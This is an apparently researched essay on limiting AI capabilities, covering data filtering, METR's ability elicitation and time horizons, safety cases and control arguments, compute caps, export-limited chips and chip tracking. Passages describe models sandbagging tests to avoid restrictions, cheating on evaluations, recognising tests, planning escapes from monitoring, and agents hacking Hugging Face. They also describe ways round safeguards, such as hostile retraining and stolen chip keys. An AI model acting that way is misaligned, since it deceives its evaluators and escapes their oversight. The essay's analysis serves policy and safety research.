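Removing dangerous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed their model's chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues reported no such harm, but they excluded virology and medical genetics from their tests of general knowledge and harmless biology because these subjects overlap too much with the material they wanted to remove. Their result is therefore much less reassuring for vaccine developers than for lawyers or programmers.

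Mistakes in filtering training data are also slow to correct. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology filters without retraining the model. If it had removed too much from the training data, it would have had to train the model on the missing material afterwards or wait for the next model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users a model connected to a database of the missing information. That would work on the provider's servers, where the provider can control who has access to the database.

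A capable model may also work out some of what the filter removed, such as a method that follows from general chemistry, though it can't deduce the result of an experiment it has never read about. Rathi and Radford note that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities.

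Filtering is therefore probably better suited to biology, where many tasks depend on specialised facts, than to hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and removing every text about programming would cost a model most of its commercial value. The best experiments on filtering used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and a model a hundred times larger may be better at working out the missing information.

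Filtering also does less to change how a model behaves than what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but can be rude or obey a bad request without them. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out descriptions of how AI systems could deceive people, which they hope would make models less able and less inclined to deceive. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this would reduce the ability more than the inclination.

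The clearest limit is that a model can use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well when given these passages. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

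Modern agents can search the web by themselves, so an attacker may not have to find the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the material without the model's help. That is a good answer when the search turns up clear instructions, but it is less convincing when the information is scattered across twenty technical papers, because a model that understands the surrounding science could piece it together for a reader who doesn't.

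## Measuring what a capped model could do

A cap's safety margin is the gap between the cap and the most the machine can do, so measuring the margin requires knowing that maximum. Engineers find an aircraft's top speed through flight tests. A test pilot raises the speed in small steps while instruments record temperature, vibration and strain, and engineers compare the readings with their predictions before allowing the next step. People can still dispute the result, as they do with the MiG-25, but the highest and lowest figures for that aircraft differ by only 13 percent.

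An AI model's performance depends on the prompts, tools, time and further training that testers give it, so one estimate of its ability can be several times as high as another.

### How testers draw out a model's ability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR elicits a model's abilities. Its staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. They try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger set, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Afterwards they check whether the model ran out of its computing allowance, which would make its score too low, or cheated, which would make it too high. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

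METR sums up the results as a time horizon. Skilled people attempt most of the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the time they needed to how often the model succeeds. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures task difficulty in human hours, and the model typically works several times faster.

The choice of scaffold can change the score. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old testing software and 6.0 minutes with the new. That difference almost vanished on a larger set of tasks. Revising the tasks affected some models more. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

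### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Cases* that it is harder to prove a model lacks an ability than to demonstrate that it has one, because a failure may come from a poor prompt or a missing tool. They recommend fine-tuning the model on worked examples of the task. If it still fails after training on good demonstrations, it probably lacks the ability. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because that method needs some successes to reward, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with their password-locked models.

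Fine-tuning can also miss an ability if the examples are too few or too alike, if the training goes wrong, or if the model can do the task only by a method that the examples don't use.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it recognised the test and had learned a goal in training that a high score would obstruct, for instance by leading its developer to add restrictions. Fine-tuning should expose simple sandbagging, but Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced model might also resist it. The password-locked models provide little evidence about this risk, because they hid an ability but didn't resist attempts to recover it.

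Evaluators therefore look at more than scores. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. Both kinds of evidence could mislead, because a model could plan without writing the plan down and a developer could be wrong about its own model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it lists as limitations that it may be underestimating those capabilities and how often models recognise tests.

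The tests may also be too easy to show the most a model can do. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

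Harder tests are expensive because people have to attempt them first. The blog post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Doubling the task length doubles the hours. METR has often had to estimate how long tasks take people instead of timing them, and in its January 2026 set it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

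### Two arguments that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries use them, and Clymer and colleagues worked out how an AI developer could write one. The developer might argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even with every restriction removed. Or it might argue that the unrestricted model could, but that safeguards prevent it, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. A third option, which covers most refusal training, is to argue that a capable model reliably behaves well. Clymer and colleagues expect that making this argument convincingly for advanced models will require fundamental research advances.

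Testing inability directly would mean asking a model to build a weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that call on the same skills. One of Clymer and colleagues' examples is a set of questions related to bioweapons. For a theft of another model's weights, they suggest asking the model to find flaws in a login system. An inability argument then needs support for four claims:

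| Claim | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the harm | Expert analysis of the steps involved | The model or its user finds a route that avoids the tested skill |
| The model really can't do the tasks | Failure after careful prompting and fine-tuning | Poor elicitation, or sandbagging |
| It will remain unable while people use it | A wide margin, forecasts and repeated tests | New tools, further training, or learning from conversations |
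| The testers are about as resourceful as attackers | A comparison of their skills, time and motives | Attackers think of a strategy that the testers missed |

A developer can make the argument more cautious by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. If a model can't complete a simplified cyberattack in a laboratory, it is probably far from being able to carry out a real one, but a model that fails only the hardest version may need just one better tool to succeed.

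A control argument needs the same kinds of evidence, but about whether users or the model can get past the safeguards. It also requires the developer to keep the weights secure, so it doesn't work for an open-weight model. OpenAI's hostile retraining of gpt-oss was closer to a test of inability, although OpenAI did not try to show that the model was harmless.

The safeguards also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months, ending in April 2026. Testing the classifiers would not have revealed this gap. Finding it required comparing the list of places where people used the models with the list of places where the filters ran.

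Clymer and colleagues note that testers have some advantages over attackers. Testers know how the safeguards work, can revise their attacks quickly and can get help from AI. But when the danger comes from the model itself, human testers also have to be as good as the model at planning an escape. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that this is difficult to claim once a model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. Monitoring also becomes harder when the model does work that people can't easily check.

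Both arguments therefore weaken as models improve, but the argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities should fail sooner. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on this argument at first and later have to argue that safeguards keep those abilities from causing harm. By 2025, some companies had made that change in their arguments about biological weapons.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

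In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

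This judgment concerns what the models might do on their own and has little bearing on misuse. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's report covers chemical and biological weapons under a separate heading. A model too weak to sabotage its developer's work without being caught may still be capable enough to help someone poison people.

The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its reasoning was coherent but could not check the underlying data. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, which it has since given up for METR's embedded staff. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

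METR had much better access when it examined the risk that AI would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come well before the danger. Still, they suggest that Anthropic may have misjudged how close its models were to the threshold.

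A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. Developers spend most of their effort making models more capable, which removes this protection.

### How long a margin lasts

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a dangerous project is *k* times as long as the tasks that the best models complete half the time, the margin lasts

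3.6 × log₂ *k* months

A fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months, because log₂ *k* is 2. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, so a fourfold margin would protect until about the middle of 2027 against a project that takes a skilled person 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

Earlier estimates of the doubling time, which METR published in *Time Horizon 1.1*, give different results:

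| Trend | Doubling time | Fourfold margin lasts | Tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 12.9 months | 21.4 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months | 14.3 months |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months | 9.7 months |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 12.0 months |

Widening the margin from fourfold to tenfold adds less than five months at the latest rate, so a developer can't gain many years of safety this way.

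The calculation assumes a steady pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. If the doubling time halved after the first doubling, a fourfold margin would last 5.4 months. The pace has also been hard to forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January 2026 she predicted a longest horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

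It also assumes that the dangerous ability grows as fast as software skill. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. Self-driving improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, and at that rate a fourfold margin would last more than three years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train on them.

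Models seem to lag on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. So the seven-month figure is most relevant to harms such as hacking, where an attacker can quickly see whether an attempt worked. It may be too short for a biological weapon, which also takes laboratory work.

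A further assumption is that the present horizon has been measured correctly. Cotra notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. A 48-hour project was four times too long for that model at the central estimate, but within its reach at the top of the range. METR has since added longer tasks, which should improve the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent across the methods tried. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. That shift is equivalent to about 4.3 months of progress, so a seven-month margin might be three months or nearly a year, unless the same error affects the estimate for the dangerous project.

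Finally, the 50 percent mark is a convention, and an attacker may accept worse odds. METR's curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so if a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks one-fifth as long as its horizon, the curve predicts 20 percent success on tasks five times as long as the horizon. Those tasks lie outside a fourfold margin. Repeated attempts would help less than the 20 percent figure suggests, because much of the variation in success is between tasks rather than between attempts. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A developer would need to know which group the dangerous project belonged to.

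Delays in reporting use up part of any margin. METR published its October review 97 days after the 15 July cut-off for Anthropic's report. If the horizon of the best models doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown by about 85 percent in that time.

### Gains after release

METR's trend compares successive models, but a single model's margin can also shrink after release. Although its weights don't improve by themselves, people keep finding better ways to use it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem in steps and substantially raised what language models could do. If a better scaffold doubled a released model's horizon, it would immediately halve a fourfold margin, the same reduction as 3.6 months of ordinary progress.

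METR's trend already includes some of these gains, because its staff choose a suitable scaffold for each new model. Adding a separate allowance for better tools to the seven-month calculation would count those gains twice. The allowance matters more for a developer that tests a model once and leaves it in service for years. More efficient training also lets other developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so the original developer's caps cover a shrinking share of the models that have it.

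Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with capability gains after release. The developer can show that the model is so far from dangerous that no likely improvement would matter, as with GPT-2, an early and very weak language model. Or the developer can watch for better scaffolds, retest the model and withdraw it if necessary. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy, so the margin set at release for an open-weight model such as Ergo has to allow for every tool, prompt and training method that anyone may later try on it.

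## Computing power as a physical limit on AI

Computing power is the nearest thing AI has to a physical limit. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Ergo still needs chips to run it, and removing its refusals doesn't reduce the number needed. A MiG-25 pilot could exceed Mach 2.83 by accepting damage to the aircraft, but a developer with too few chips can't get a stronger model by accepting damage to the chips. The computing limit does loosen over time, as researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, whereas air striking an aircraft at Mach 2.83 is as hot today as it was in 1970.

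### What a large training run takes

Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of text. Two go into predicting the token and four into working out how to correct the weights. The total is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. With 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens, *C* is about 10^26.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. In a large training run, it may reach 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 116 days on 25,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run draws 35 megawatts and uses about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

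Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has, so many chips have to work together. Each weight commonly takes up about 16 bytes during training, because the algorithm also stores a record of recent corrections to it. A model with 500 billion weights therefore needs about 8 terabytes, the combined memory of 100 H100 chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and if the links between them are slow, they sit idle while they wait.

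A developer short of chips can train for longer, but this helps only up to a point. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year and the developer can't change them during a run. If the run starts after *s* years and must finish by year *T*, its result depends on 6^*s* × (*T* − *s*). This product is greatest when the run lasts 1/ln 6 years, or 6.7 months. A developer with more time than that would do better to wait and start with improved methods.

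Chips also have a damage limit, since heat can ruin them. An H100 slows itself down before it reaches that limit, so it has the kind of automatic limiter that the MiG-25 apparently lacked. The limiter protects the chip but doesn't restrict what the model may do.

### How many copies the chips can run

A model needs about two operations per weight to write a token, so one that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Chips are less efficient at writing than at training because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At 10 percent of its top speed, an H100 would produce 500 tokens a second, enough for ten copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. The 25,000 chips from the training run could therefore run about 250,000 copies.

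Somebody who steals or downloads the weights may have far fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 13 H100s just to hold them. If it uses 100 billion of those weights at a time, the 13 chips could run about 130 copies, or fewer if each copy had to keep long documents in memory.

Limited computing power is most useful against harms that need many copies of an AI, such as attacking thousands of companies at once. It gives little protection when one good answer is enough to cause harm. The limit also weakens as developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

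### Testing a cap of 10^26 operations

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they take on extra duties if they do. The law has a separate threshold for reporting incidents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet it.

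A true cap would forbid larger runs, and a cap of 10^26 would have stopped fewer models than many people expected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent gains in capability to algorithmic progress. Public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so without a developer's records, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had obeyed a cap.

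Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms improve. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, then fitted the equation

capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *F* is training compute, *k* is the effect of adding more of it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe but differed in compute. The estimates of *k* averaged 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

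The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Two of the three Llama families gave factors of 4 and 5, and the third gave 20, which Ho and colleagues find somewhat suspect. The table shows how much the rate matters.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 operations buy after one year | After two years | Cap that would hold capability steady for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
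| 1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 |

The middle columns give the compute that the original methods would have needed for the same result. Under a fixed compute cap, AI can still become more capable as methods improve, just as an aircraft with a fixed fuel ration can fly farther each year if its engine keeps getting more efficient.

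Such a cap could still slow progress. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the gain would have been about 0.3 units with compute held fixed. A cap that every leading developer obeyed would have cut the pace by a little under half. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, time horizons would have tripled each year instead of growing 7.6-fold.

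The slowdown might be larger, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test for this effect and assumed that gains were the same at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether past algorithmic progress would have been slower if companies had not built so many data centres. If so, the sixfold figure is too high for a world with a cap. AI that automates research could instead speed up algorithmic progress.

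### Smaller runs are harder to find

A government enforcing a cap would look for large groups of chips. A hundred-day training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H100s. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, about 800 could produce an equally capable model in the same time two years later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware also delivers about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, and concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start.

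Kaplan's disclosure started a debate about this on the forum LessWrong. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. The post noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them.

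Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest. He calculated that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of the same level would still take 10^26. His reply is a fair defence of monitoring for now, but the same arithmetic implies that the necessary compute will keep falling. Nesov's figures for Fable are guesses, and he had just lowered an earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus models because of Kaplan's disclosure.

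### Limiting research as well as training

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Efficiency gains from better algorithms weaken a cap on training runs, and a limit on experiments could slow those gains.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20, while 51 percent serves customers. Companies would log the chip-hours, purpose and user of every job. They concede that basic logs would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel research, but they think more auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding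 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, which would supply some of the necessary information.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in its first stage of training. Developers would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, because it also falls when algorithms improve. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a model could become much better at hacking without any change in its loss. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks a complete scheme would have to compensate for the drawbacks of loss.

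### Slower chips for export

Governments can also restrict the chips themselves. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculating speed and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that calculates at almost the same speed for AI work but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

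The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The chips' slower links made training harder, so its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication and designed the model to send less data between machines. The run took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of a 10^26 cap.

In October 2023 the United States extended its rules to cover the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed but more and faster memory. The lower speed therefore hurt training much more than it hurt running finished models, so it did less to limit how many copies of a model could run.

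Whether the H800's limit is physical depends on how Nvidia imposed it. A chipmaker can impose a physical limit by blowing tiny fuses that permanently disable part of a chip. It can also impose a software cap through firmware, the software built into a device, but somebody might remove that cap.

### Location checks, expiring licences and limits on linking

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond comes from no more than about 100 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer because no signal travels faster than light. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. The distance limit is physical, but someone could still steal the key or alter the program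 that uses it.

Under an expiring licence, the chip would count its operations or hours and slow down when its allowance ran out. The owner would then need a new code signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, who could refuse to renew a missing chip's licence. The limit would be a software cap built into the chip, since the chip could physically keep working.

A limit on linking chips would let each one communicate at full speed only with a fixed group. A group of 256 H100s would need 31 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, though it could still run about 2,500 copies of the model in the earlier example. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the group could match the result of that run in about ten months. Developers can also train across separate groups with methods that exchange results only every few hundred steps. The limit would be physical if the chip lacked the extra connections,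 and a software cap if firmware blocked them.

| Limit | Type | How somebody might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips, memory and power | Physical | Better algorithms or more hardware |
| Slower links, as in the H800 | Physical or firmware | Methods that exchange less data |
| Location check | Software that relies on the speed of light | A stolen key or remote use |
| Expiring licence | Software inside hardware | A stolen signing key or an altered chip |
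| Fixed group of chips | Physical or firmware | Training in separate groups |

### Chip tracking in 2026

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A program on the customer's servers reports the chips' health and inventory, and the system combines these reports with signal delays to estimate their location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

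Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and the research centre CSET estimates that such checks are accurate to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, because a customer in China could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The US Commerce Department has issued separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia plans to apply.

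Congress was considering adding a broader requirement, the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for approximate location.

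The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler could move the evidence first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and inspecting this way would add little cost.

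An owner who wants to tamper with a chip has physical access to it, as the miners did with Nvidia's capped graphics card, and may have help from a government's laboratories. Extracting the key from one chip may not unlock others if each chip has its own key. A stolen signing key or leaked genuine firmware would be far worse, because it could unlock every chip.

Tracking gives Nvidia, and potentially the US government, information about how many chips a customer has and where they are. With an expiring licence, the issuer could also shut down a foreign hospital's or bank's computers during a dispute by refusing to renew it. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, partly because hackers could use them too. A check that only reports a chip's location raises fewer of these concerns, but it can't stop a smuggled chip from working.

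Fleet Intelligence is free to customers and runs on chips they already own. Changing the circuits is slower and more expensive because it requires a new chip design, and it doesn't affect chips already in use. Those chips become more useful for evading a cap as algorithms improve.
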